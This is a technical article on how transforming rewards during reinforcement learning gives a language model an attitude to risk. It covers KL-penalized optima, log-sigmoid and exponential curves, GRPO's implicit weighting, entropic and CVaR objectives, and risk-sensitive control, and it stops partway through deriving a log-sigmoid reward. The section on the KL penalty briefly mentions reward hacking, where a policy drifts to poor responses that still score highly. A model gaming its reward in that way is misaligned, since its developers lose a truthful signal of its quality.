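# How transforming rewards gives a language model an attitude to risk

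## When changing the reward scale changes what a model learns

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own answers. The model samples a response to a prompt, a checker or a second network scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the sampling is random, a single prompt yields a spread of scores, and whoever designs the training has to decide which spreads are better. Designers usually prefer the spread with the highest average. A reward transform changes that preference by applying an increasing function f to each score before averaging. The shape of f determines whether weak or outstanding answers carry the most weight. Economists use the same kind of curve to describe people's attitudes to risk, and their terms apply here too. An objective is risk-averse if it values a spread of rewards below its average,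 risk-seeking if it values it above the average, and risk-neutral if it uses the average itself.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy π is the model treated as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The base policy, π₀, is the model before reward training. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how this training differs from classical reinforcement learning, where an agent acts many times and each action changes its situation. For a language model, the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the response does not affect the next prompt.

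The reward r(x,y) usually comes from either a reward model or a checker. A reward model is a network trained to predict human judgments, mostly from comparisons in which people pick the better of two responses. The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Under that assumption, a response with a reward 2 points higher wins about 88% of the time. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, comparison data cannot fix the zero point of the scale (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book). A checker computes a verifiable reward, typically 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

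Training then maximizes the expected reward, the average over responses that the policy samples, usually with a charge for leaving the base policy:

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy moves probability onto responses that the base policy rarely gave. A larger β keeps the trained policy closer to the base policy. The penalty is there because reward models are imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from the base policy will produce poor responses that score highly, a failure known as reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking.

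### Why the shape of the curve is an attitude to risk

Suppose one policy gets a reward of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, while a second policy gets 2 every time. Both average 2. Now suppose the rewards are transformed by a concave function (one that flattens towards the top), such as log σ(r − 2), the log-sigmoid centred at 2. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 become −2.13, −0.69 and −0.13. The first policy now averages −1.13, which is worse than the second policy's −0.69, because falling from 2 to 0 lowers the transformed reward by 1.43, while climbing from 2 to 4 raises it by only 0.57.

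A convex curve gets steeper as the reward rises. Under exp(r/2), rewards of 0, 2 and 4 become 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the gamble averages 4.19, which beats the 2.72 for a sure 2. In general, E[f(r)] is at most f(E[r]) when f is concave and at least f(E[r]) when f is convex (Jensen's inequality).

The transformed averages are hard to compare because each curve has its own units. The certainty equivalent converts them back. It is the sure reward c that is worth as much as the gamble, so that f(c) = E[f(r)]. For this gamble it is 1.26 under the log-sigmoid and 2.87 under the exponential, on either side of the plain average of 2. (For exponential curves in general it equals (1/λ) log E[exp(λr)], the entropic objective, with λ = 1/2 here.)

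*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) uses the same convention for agents that play Atari games, where concave utility means risk aversion, convex utility means risk seeking, and linear utility means risk neutrality. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) applies the economists' utility curves to the rewards used to train language models.

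### When the curve makes no difference

For a single prompt, applying an increasing function f to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged if each response has a fixed reward and the policy can be any distribution over responses. The expected value of f(r) is an average of the values f(r(y)), and an average can't exceed its largest value, so the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. Because f is increasing, that response is the same before and after the transform. Log-sigmoid, exponential and raw reward therefore all lead to the same policy.

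This case differs from the gamble above because the economist's gambler faces lotteries that the world supplies. Here the randomness comes from the policy, and an unrestricted policy can eliminate it. A curve therefore has an effect only when this idealization fails. In practice it fails for several reasons, of which the KL penalty, discussed below, has the simplest mathematics.

Transforming the reward can also change what a model learns when rewards are random. The same response can earn different scores if it starts a conversation with a simulated user, or if a grader model samples its verdict. Suppose response A always earns 2, while response B earns 0 or 5 with equal chance. B has the higher average, 2.5, so an unrestricted policy trained on raw reward without a KL penalty always gives B. Under a log-sigmoid centered at 2, B averages −1.09 and A gets −0.69, so the same training produces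 a policy that always gives A.

Prompts also share the model's parameters, so an update that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines this effect for objectives that shift effort between prompts. If an update raises the reward on one prompt from 2 to 5 and lowers it on another from 2 to 0, the total raw reward rises by 1. Under a log-sigmoid centered at a reward of 2, the first prompt gains 0.64 and the second loses 1.43, so the same update lowers the total.

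Finally, training stops short of the exact optimum in practice, so its speed matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this speed depends on the variance of the reward across the responses that the policy is likely to produce. An increasing transform can change this variance while leaving every ranking the same. It therefore doesn't affect accuracy, the share of response pairs ranked correctly, which is how people mostly judge reward models. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance at the start of training. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, it also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly.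 The paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

A transform can greatly change the variance of rewards. Between rewards of 4 and 6, the raw gap is 2, while the log-sigmoid gap is 0.11, about an eighteenth as much. Rescaling, as Razin and colleagues do when they normalize rewards in their experiments, can restore the overall size of the signal but not the relative gaps. Two transforms that would eventually lead to the same model may therefore produce quite different models when the computing budget runs out.

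### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the penalty in place the best policy has an exact formula. Fix a prompt and maximize

Σ π(y) f(r(y)) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

over all π whose probabilities sum to 1. Attach a multiplier ν to that constraint and differentiate with respect to π(y):

f(r(y)) − β[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + ν = 0.

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + f(r(y))/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiate, and the optimum is

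π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(f(r(y))/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation for the raw reward, and putting f(r) in place of r changes nothing in it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result another way. The objective equals β[log Z − KL(π‖π*)], so raising it means moving closer to π*. That version is useful because it also covers a network that cannot represent π* exactly: the best such a network can do is get as near to π* as its parameters allow, in that particular measure of distance.

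Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp([f(r(a)) − f(r(b))]/β).

Only gaps in transformed reward matter, so adding a constant to f changes nothing, and multiplying f by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the base policy, whatever f and β are. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trace part of the loss of variety in trained models to this fact, since a rare correct answer stays rare relative to an equally rewarded common one. The rest comes from the exponential, which can turn a small difference in reward into a large change in the odds. At β = 0.001, which they give as an example of weak regularization, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about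 22,000.

We can illustrate the effect of the curves with a prompt that has three possible responses, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 2 and 4. The best response is also the rarest.

| Objective | β | Share at reward 0 | Share at reward 2 | Share at reward 4 | KL | Average raw reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Raw reward | 1 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
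| Log-sigmoid centred at 2 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 3.06 |
| exp(r/2) | 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 3.07 |
| Log-sigmoid centred at 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2.16 |
| exp(r/2) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.04 | 3.90 |

Of the three trained policies with a KL of about 0.92, the one trained with the concave log-sigmoid almost never gives the worst response, but it also gives the best one less often than the policy trained on raw reward. The convex exponential produces the best response more often than raw reward does, and the worst twice as often. These differences arise because the transformations change the gaps between rewards. Raw reward multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the lower one by 7.4 at each step. The log-sigmoid multiplies them by about 54 on the step from 0 to 2 and by 4.8 on the step from 2 to 4, while the exponential multiplies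 them by 2.4 and then by 11.

Both curves also lower the average reward a little. This is unavoidable, because the raw-reward optimum has the highest average reward possible at a given KL. In exchange, the designer gets a different spread of rewards.

The last two rows are misleading as a comparison of attitudes to risk, because the same β restrains the two policies by different amounts. With β = 1, the log-sigmoid leaves 17% of the probability on the worst response and the exponential leaves 1%, even though the log-sigmoid is the risk-averse curve. The log-sigmoid has small gaps between rewards, so β = 1 keeps its policy close to the base. The same β barely restrains the exponential, so its policy moves much further.

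An experiment that changes the reward curve but keeps the KL penalty strength β fixed mixes two effects, the shape of the curve and how strongly the reward pushes the policy away from the base model. A fair test of two curves gives both the same KL budget, which limits how far the policy may move from the base. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) states the equivalence that justifies this, which is that the policy produced by penalized training also solves a problem with such a limit. Lambert describes much of the research on such training as a study of how to spend a "KL budget". Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) ran roughly this kind of test on a log-sigmoid transform in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They trained models at many penalty strengths for each reward and compared quality across the whole range of KL.

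Dymetman notes that some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty. The formula above then no longer applies, and the curve can affect what the model learns only through random rewards, shared parameters or unfinished training.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

A verifiable reward often takes only two values, and this removes the per-sample curve as a tool. Any function of such a reward has just two outputs, f(0) and f(1), so

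f(r) = f(0) + [f(1) − f(0)]·r.

When the reward can only be 0 or 1, any transform f is equivalent to a straight line, whose constant drops out and whose slope only rescales β. If one sampled answer is correct with probability p under the base policy, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by exp([f(1) − f(0)]/β). With p = 0.2, β = 1 and the raw reward, the success probability rises to 0.40. A transform that doubles the gap between f(0) and f(1) raises it to 0.65, but so does halving β. The policies are therefore the same once β is adjusted to give the same KL. Whether f is concave or convex, it creates no attitude to risk here, because there are no rewards between 0 and 1 for its curvature to affect.

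The rule about equal rewards matters here because all correct answers now get the same reward. Dymetman works through a case with three correct answers, with base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones at 0.25 each. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal probabilities of the correct answers approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which is the base policy with the wrong answers filtered out. With no KL penalty, every split of probability among the correct answers gets the maximum score of 1, including putting it all on a single answer.

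Real networks may miss the filtered policy even with a penalty. Dymetman compares a policy that is 93% correct and nearly preserves the base model's proportions with another that is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on one answer. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher. The exact optimum preserves the base model's proportions, but a network that can't reach it may lose them.

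Training can still give a model an attitude to risk through a function of the success probability p, or through an objective that scores several samples together, such as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k).

### Three places to put a curve

So far the curve has acted on the values of the rewards. It can also act on their ranks. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, built a theory of choice on this idea by changing one assumption of expected utility theory. In the standard theory, someone who prefers lottery X to lottery Y must still prefer it after a coin flip replaces both with the same third lottery Z. People regularly violate this assumption, as Dabney and colleagues note, with the Allais paradox as the well-known example. Yaari's version mixes the payments themselves and leaves the probabilities alone. The result keeps payoffs linear and bends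 the probabilities. For rewards that are never negative, the value of a spread is

V = ∫ h(G(t)) dt,

where G(t) is the chance that the reward exceeds t, and h is an increasing function from 0 to 1. If h(q) = q, this is the ordinary average. EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, a handbook entry, credits Yaari's theory with explaining behaviour at odds with expected utility but adds that it creates anomalies of its own, the mirror images of the old ones.

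For the gamble between 0 and 4, V is 4·h(1/2). Choosing h(q) = q² gives 1, which is below the average of 2 and so risk-averse. Choosing h(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² gives 3. These are the expected values of the worse and better of two draws from the gamble. In general, h(q) = 1 − (1 − q)^k gives the expected best of k draws, so scoring a set of samples by its best member reweights ranks without applying a curve to individual rewards. The conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst (or best) fraction of outcomes, belongs to the same family. *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures* (2021) gives training algorithms for this family.

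One practical advantage of applying a curve to ranks rather than values is that it needs no reference point for each prompt. With ranks, adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to V and changes no comparison, a property that *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) contrasts with expected utility. This matters because Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero. If we add 10 to all the rewards in the three-response example, a log-sigmoid still centred at 2 becomes almost flat over the whole range.

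The remaining option is to average the raw rewards on each prompt first and apply the curve to that average. The spread within a prompt then has no effect, so a prompt with a sure 2 counts the same as one with the 0-or-4 gamble. The curve instead changes how much a weak prompt counts relative to a strong one. Suppose an update raises the success probability p on a hard question from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers it on an easy one from 0.8 to 0.65. The plain average of p falls, but the average of √p rises. This is closer to an attitude to inequality between prompts than to a gambler's attitude to risk.

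*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several popular algorithms for 0/1 rewards already apply such a curve, whether or not their designers meant them to. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the group average from each sample's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the idealized limit of many samples, this amounts to maximizing 2·arcsin(√p), averaged over prompts. The slope of this curve is the weight w(p) that a prompt receives, which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves, so it is neither clearly risk-averse nor clearly risk-seeking.

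When rewards are either 0 or 1, weighting outcomes by rank is equivalent to applying a curve to the average reward, which is the success probability p. The chance that the reward exceeds t is p whenever 0 ≤ t < 1, so Yaari's integral equals h(p). For example, pass@k is the expected best reward from k draws, and it is also the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k applied to each prompt's success probability.

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much. With a single question, the problem is the same for any increasing h, and a sufficiently expressive policy at its global optimum answers every question correctly whatever h is. They compare debating algorithms to debating which loss function is best for a classifier, and write that "We do not see a reason to prefer any h more than the identity." But they assume that the policy can answer every question and that training reaches the optimum. They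 grant that the choice may affect the course of training, and that its practical effects are hard to guess when there are many questions.

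## Risk-sensitive control since 1972

The theory of risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives began with problems that require a sequence of decisions. In the standard model, a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The usual goal is to maximize the expected total reward. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, instead maximized the certainty equivalent of the total for an agent with exponential utility. For processes of limited length, they used value iteration, which computes the best choices backwards from the last one. For endless processes, they used policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a fixed decision rule and improves it. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in their survey *Markov Decision Processes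 with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, treat this as the first work in the field and add that "risk-sensitive" has often meant exponential utility ever since.

### Exponential utility and the entropic objective

Exponential utility is the curve u(x) = exp(λx)/λ, where dividing by λ keeps it increasing even when λ is negative. Its certainty equivalent is the entropic objective,

ρ_λ(X) = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)].

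A 50/50 gamble between rewards of 0 and 1 is worth 0.72 at λ = 2 and 0.28 at λ = −2. As λ approaches 0, the value approaches the mean, 0.5. As λ grows without limit, the largest reward dominates the sum inside the logarithm and the value approaches the maximum. As λ becomes very negative, the value approaches the minimum. The gamble is worth 0.93 at λ = 10 and 0.07 at λ = −10.

For small λ,

ρ_λ(X) ≈ E[X] + (λ/2)·Var(X),

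so a risk seeker pays for variance and a risk avoider charges for it. The full series, which Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, write out, continues with terms for skewness and every higher feature of the distribution. Those terms matter once λ is large. The gamble has variance 0.25, so the approximation gives 0.75 at λ = 2, which is close, but 1.75 at λ = 10, which is more than the gamble can ever pay.

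Economists measure risk aversion with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −u″(x)/u′(x), which compares the bend of the utility curve with its slope. For exponential utility, u′ = exp(λx) and u″ = λ exp(λx), so the coefficient is −λ at every level of reward. Only exponential and straight-line utilities have a constant coefficient. For the log-sigmoid centred at 2, the coefficient is σ(x − 2), which rises from nearly 0 at low rewards to nearly 1 at high ones.

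Because the coefficient is constant, adding 10 to every reward adds 10 to the certainty equivalent and changes no comparison. Among functions applied to reward values, only straight lines and exponentials have this property, so the exponential suits Bradley–Terry rewards, whose zero point is arbitrary. The units still matter, because multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by 10. A λ tuned for one reward model may therefore be far too strong for another. Jonnalagadda and colleagues suggest λ = c|μ|/σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the returns under an ordinary risk-neutral policy and c lies between −1 and 1. This keeps the variance term to at most half the size of the mean. The formula works for money or game scores, but with Bradley–Terry rewards μ, and therefore λ, would depend on the arbitrary zero point.

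### Why exponentials suit a sequence of decisions

Suppose the rewards arrive over several steps. Since exp(λ(r₁ + r₂)) = exp(λr₁)·exp(λr₂), the reward an agent has already collected multiplies the value of every remaining option by the same positive number, and so can't change which option is best. Let W(s) be the best achievable expectation of exp(λ × remaining reward) from state s. For positive λ it satisfies

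W(s) = max over a of exp(λr(s,a)) · Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′),

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. For negative λ the maximum becomes a minimum. This is the multiplicative Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation adds the immediate reward to the expected value of what follows, and here the two are multiplied.

With other curves, the best action depends on past reward as well as on the state. Suppose an agent judges its total reward by the log-sigmoid centred at 2, and its last choice is between a sure 1 and a fair gamble between 0 and 2.2. If it has collected −10 so far, it is on the nearly straight part of the curve and takes the gamble, which averages 1.1. If it has collected +10, it values the gamble the same as a sure reward of about 0.59, so it takes the sure 1. In *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) solve such problems by extending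 the state to include the reward collected so far. An ordinary Markov decision process can then handle a general utility curve, but the problem becomes larger.

### What discounting breaks

Many models multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with a discount factor γ below 1. At the second step, all remaining rewards then carry an extra factor γ, which is equivalent to replacing λ by γλ. At the third step, λ is replaced by γ²λ. An agent that starts out cautious therefore becomes steadily less so, and even with exponential utility, its best policy may change over time although the environment does not.

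Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example Jaquette published in 1976. An agent with γ = 1/2 and λ = −1 chooses between two gambles every other period. After discounting within the period, the bold gamble pays 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the cautious one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. A risk-neutral agent always picks the bold gamble, because its mean is 2 and the cautious gamble's is 1.4. At λ = −1 the certainty equivalents are 0.67 for the bold gamble and 1.10 for the cautious one, so the risk-averse agent starts with the cautious one. Two periods later its effective λ is −1/4, the certainty equivalents are 1.52 and 1.26, and the optimal plan switches permanently to the bold gamble.

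A plan is time-consistent if it remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again at a later stage. This plan is not time-consistent, because if the agent replans after two periods with λ = −1, it chooses the cautious gamble again.

Porteus proposed an alternative in 1975, which was to hold λ fixed at every step:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + (1/λ) log Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(λγV(s′)) }.

An unchanging policy solves this equation, and in Jaquette's example it picks the cautious gamble every time. But V is now a chain of certainty equivalents, each applied to the next, instead of the certainty equivalent of the total discounted reward.

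Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, worked out how the two criteria relate for risk-averse agents. For any unchanging policy, the value from Porteus's recursion is never higher than the true certainty equivalent. The recursion can still rank actions wrongly, as their three-state counterexample shows. One action gives a reward of 0 and then 4 with probability 1/2, while the other gives 0.5 and then 4 with probability 1/4. The recursion ranks the second action higher for every γ, but when γ is close enough to 1, the first is better on total discounted reward, because most of the decisions come after the effective λ has decayed. In tasks that are sure to end and never give negative rewards, the optimal values under the two criteria differ by at most an amount proportional to 1 − γ. With no discount at all, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note,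 the two criteria are the same.

Another of the paper's examples shows how strongly a modest λ can act. A risky action gives a reward of 1 per step but carries a 1% chance of falling into a state that gives −10 forever, a loss of 100 at γ = 0.9. A safe action gives 0. The risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.92 and the safe one at 0.83, so it takes the risk. At λ = −0.11, the recursion puts the risky action at −47.6 and the safe one at 0. Research on the recursive form continues. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that can query a simulator, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) considers one that has only a fixed set of past data.

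### Learning from samples

The equations above take the transition probabilities as known. A reinforcement learner usually has only samples, and the entropic objective is the logarithm of an average, so estimates of it from samples are biased. For the fair gamble between 0 and 1 at λ = −2, an estimate from one sample is just that sample's reward, so the estimates average 0.5, which is the risk-neutral value. With two samples per estimate they average 0.39, still above the true value of 0.28.

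Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, objected to exponential utility on these grounds. They wrote that it required time-dependent policies under discounting and that no learning algorithm could work from samples alone. Their alternative, which Mihatsch and Neuneier developed further in 2002, changes Q-learning. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted reward that follows action a in state s. After each step it computes a surprise,

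d = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

and moves Q(s,a) a fraction of the way in that direction. Neuneier and Mihatsch multiply good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, with κ between −1 and 1. For the fair gamble between 0 and 1 the estimate settles where (1 − κ)(1 − q) = (1 + κ)q, which gives q = (1 − κ)/2. A κ of 0.43 therefore produces about the same 0.28 as λ = −2. The rules diverge when the stakes grow. For a gamble between 0 and 10, κ = 0.43 gives 2.85, ten times as much, while λ = −2 gives 0.35, barely above the worst case.

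They tested the rule on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. With κ at 0.9, the agent bought in only five situations. With the full worst-case rule it never bought, and they considered that policy useless in practice. They also simulated 10,000 runs from a state where a crash was likely. Policies with κ at 0.2 and 0.4 had fewer losses than the neutral policy, and the gains did not differ significantly.

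In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013) put both approaches into one family by applying a utility curve to the difference between an outcome and its current valuation. An exponential curve gives the entropic objective, and a line with a kink at zero gives the κ rule. In a sequential investment task, risk-sensitive Q-learning fitted people's choices significantly better than standard Q-learning did.

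Exponential utility can be learned from samples, despite earlier complaints that it could not. Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, gave a counterpart of Q-learning that converges with probability one. Thoppe and colleagues have now done the same for discounted problems, using Porteus's recursion. One of their two algorithms tracks the average inside the logarithm with a separate, faster estimate. The other learns exp(−|λ|Q) directly, so the average is outside the logarithm and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. Both converge, but the guarantees cover only problems small enough to store a value for every state and action.

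Larger networks usually learn by policy gradient instead, which raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. For the entropic objective the gradient is

∇ρ_λ = (1/λ) · E[exp(λr) ∇ log π(y)] / E[exp(λr)].

At λ = 2, a response that scores 3 points higher than another counts about 400 times as much, so one lucky sample can determine the whole update. With negative λ, the worst response can determine it instead. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) say that high variance and numerical instability limited earlier methods of this kind to simple tasks.

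### CVaR and the cost of learning from a tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average reward over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the fair gamble between 0 and 1, the worst 80% of outcomes consist of the 50% with reward 0 and another 30% with reward 1, so the CVaR at α = 0.8 is 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38. At α = 0.5 and below, it is 0. Unlike the entropic objective, CVaR scales with the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the CVaR by ten.

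An equivalent formula is more convenient for training:

CVaR_α(X) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − X, 0)] }.

The best η is v, the reward below which a fraction α of outcomes fall. Because η is already at its best value, small changes in it have no first-order effect, and we can differentiate with v held fixed. For continuously distributed rewards this gives

∇CVaR_α = E[(r(y) − v) ∇ log π(y) | r(y) ≤ v].

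Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient as a conditional expectation of this kind and built an estimator on it. Only responses with r(y) ≤ v enter the gradient, so a learner needs on the order of 1/α times as many samples to match the precision of an ordinary average. In a batch of 1,000 responses with α = 0.05, 50 enter the gradient and the other 950 only help locate v. *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) uses an estimator with the same structure, which discards every sample on the wrong side of an estimated quantile.

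With rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient can be zero. If the success probability is p, the CVaR is 0 until p exceeds 1 − α, and (p − 1 + α)/α after that. At α = 0.1, a model that solves a problem on 60% of its attempts and one that solves it on 80% both have a CVaR of 0, because the worst tenth of each model's attempts are all failures. The objective therefore doesn't favor the better model.

CVaR has its own difficulties in sequential problems. Jonnalagadda and colleagues list time-inconsistent policies and non-convex objectives, which are hard to optimize. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz cite a 2015 paper by Chow and colleagues for a numerical algorithm and a link to robust optimization, which plans for the worst among several possible models. Researchers have since applied CVaR to language models and to ensembles of reward models.

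### The risk seeker inside the KL penalty

The entropic objective also appears in ordinary training with a KL penalty, where nobody has asked for an attitude to risk. In the form that Dymetman uses, the penalized objective is β[log Z − KL(π‖π*)], where π* is the best policy and Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy. The KL term is zero when π = π*, so

max over π of { E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀) } = β log E_π₀[exp(r/β)].

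The right-hand side is the entropic objective at λ = 1/β, applied to the rewards of the base policy. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 2 and 4, the base policy's average reward is 1.20. Training at β = 1 raises the average to 3.11 with a KL of 0.92, which leaves a net value of 2.19, the same value the formula gives without any training.

So a designer who is indifferent to risk, but trains with a KL penalty, values base models as a risk seeker would. For example, at β = 1, a base model that always scores 2 is worth 2, while one that scores 0 or 4 with equal chance is worth 3.33. The second is worth more because training can select its better responses. Once trained, it gives the 4-point answer 98% of the time, so little of the gamble remains. This holds only for spread that the policy controls. If a grader instead tosses a coin between 0 and 4 after the model has written its response,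 training has nothing to select, and the second model is also worth 2.

Reversing the signs gives the risk-averse version:

min over q of { E_q[r] + β·KL(q‖π₀) } = −β log E_π₀[exp(−r/β)].

Here an adversary shifts probability towards bad outcomes, subject to a KL penalty. In the three-response example at β = 1, the adversary raises the share of zero-reward responses from 50% to 90%, and the value falls to 0.59. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz relate this form to robust decision-making, because being risk-averse under known probabilities amounts to being risk-neutral while fearing that the probabilities are somewhat wrong. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* extend the idea to sequences, as a game in which an opponent chooses the distribution of the next state at every step.

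### A test in simulated environments

Jonnalagadda and colleagues based a learning algorithm on this duality. Any distribution q gives a lower bound on the logarithm of the average, and the bound is exact when q is the tilted distribution, the counterpart of π* above. The bound replaces a quantity that is hard to estimate with one that a network can learn.

The first test was on CliffWalking, a grid where the short route runs along a cliff edge. Over five random seeds, the final paths averaged 17.0 steps at λ = −0.01, 15.5 at λ = 0 and 15.0 at λ = 0.01. The risk-averse agent (λ = −0.01) kept farthest from the edge. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes where the agent saw only current blood glucose, the agent with λ = −0.01 kept an adult patient stable, while a standard risk-neutral algorithm drove glucose to a fatal low.

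The third test was a portfolio of ten large US stocks and a proxy for the rest of the market. The agents trained on data from 2013 to 2019 and traded on data from 2021 to 2023. They gained between 22% and 46% with the three risk-averse settings and lost between 50% and 90% with the four neutral or risk-seeking settings. A competing method that applies CVaR to a learned distribution of returns did better than the setting chosen using 2020 data. It gained 47%, compared with 22%, and its worst decline was smaller.

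These results are weaker evidence for exponential utility than they look, because it is unclear how much of the cautious behaviour it produced. The neutral portfolio lost 90%, more than the most risk-seeking one, so something besides the attitude to risk was going wrong. CliffWalking has no randomness in its transitions, so the best fixed route is the same for every λ, and the differences between routes must come from the randomness of the policies or from the learning procedure. The algorithm also fits q to the transitions it observes, so q approaches the true probabilities instead of the tilted ones. According to the paper itself, the value estimates in this limit are those of ordinary risk-neutral learning, on a reward adjusted for how unpredictable the next state is.

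### What carries over to language models

When a language model's whole response counts as one action, most of the difficulties with sequences disappear, because there is no later decision at which λ could have decayed and no earlier reward to track. Treating each token as a separate action changes little. The next state is the text so far plus the chosen token, and the reward comes only at the end, so an undiscounted objective gives the same answer whether one applies the certainty equivalent once or at each step.

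A training batch contains a limited number of responses per prompt, so the same statistical difficulties remain: estimates of the log-average are biased, one sample can dominate the exponential weights, and methods that use only a tail waste the samples outside it. RS-GRPO and TTT-Discover, two recent methods for training language models with exponential weights, have to work within these limits.

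The dynamic problems return when the model acts as an agent in an environment that is itself random, where a website may fail or a user may answer in different ways. If training discounts later rewards, the agent's caution will either fade during a task or depart from the stated objective, depending on which recursion the designer uses. If the reward accumulates over several subtasks and the curve isn't exponential, the best next action depends on the score so far. Under a log-sigmoid, the agent should avoid risk after a good start and be close to risk-neutral after a bad one. It can do this only if its context includes the running score or enough information to infer it.

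## Log-sigmoid rewards that put weak answers first

In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced the log-sigmoid curve used in the earlier examples. Every increasing curve preserves a reward model's rankings, so rankings alone can't determine which curve to use. Wang and colleagues chose theirs by first deciding that training should produce the answers the base policy gives when its answer is good.

### Deriving the curve

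Let G = 1 mean that a response is good. The target is the base policy conditioned on G = 1, and Bayes' rule gives

π_target(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p(G = 1|y).

We could sample from this target by drawing responses from the base policy and keeping each one with probability p(G = 1|y). To control how selective the target is, Wang and colleagues raise that probability to the power 1/β. KL-regularized training on a transformed reward u leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y) exp(u(y)/β), as shown earlier, and the two expressions match when

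u(y) = log p(G = 1|y).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) had already interpreted this kind of training as conditioning the base policy on an event. The new step was to define the event in terms of human preferences.

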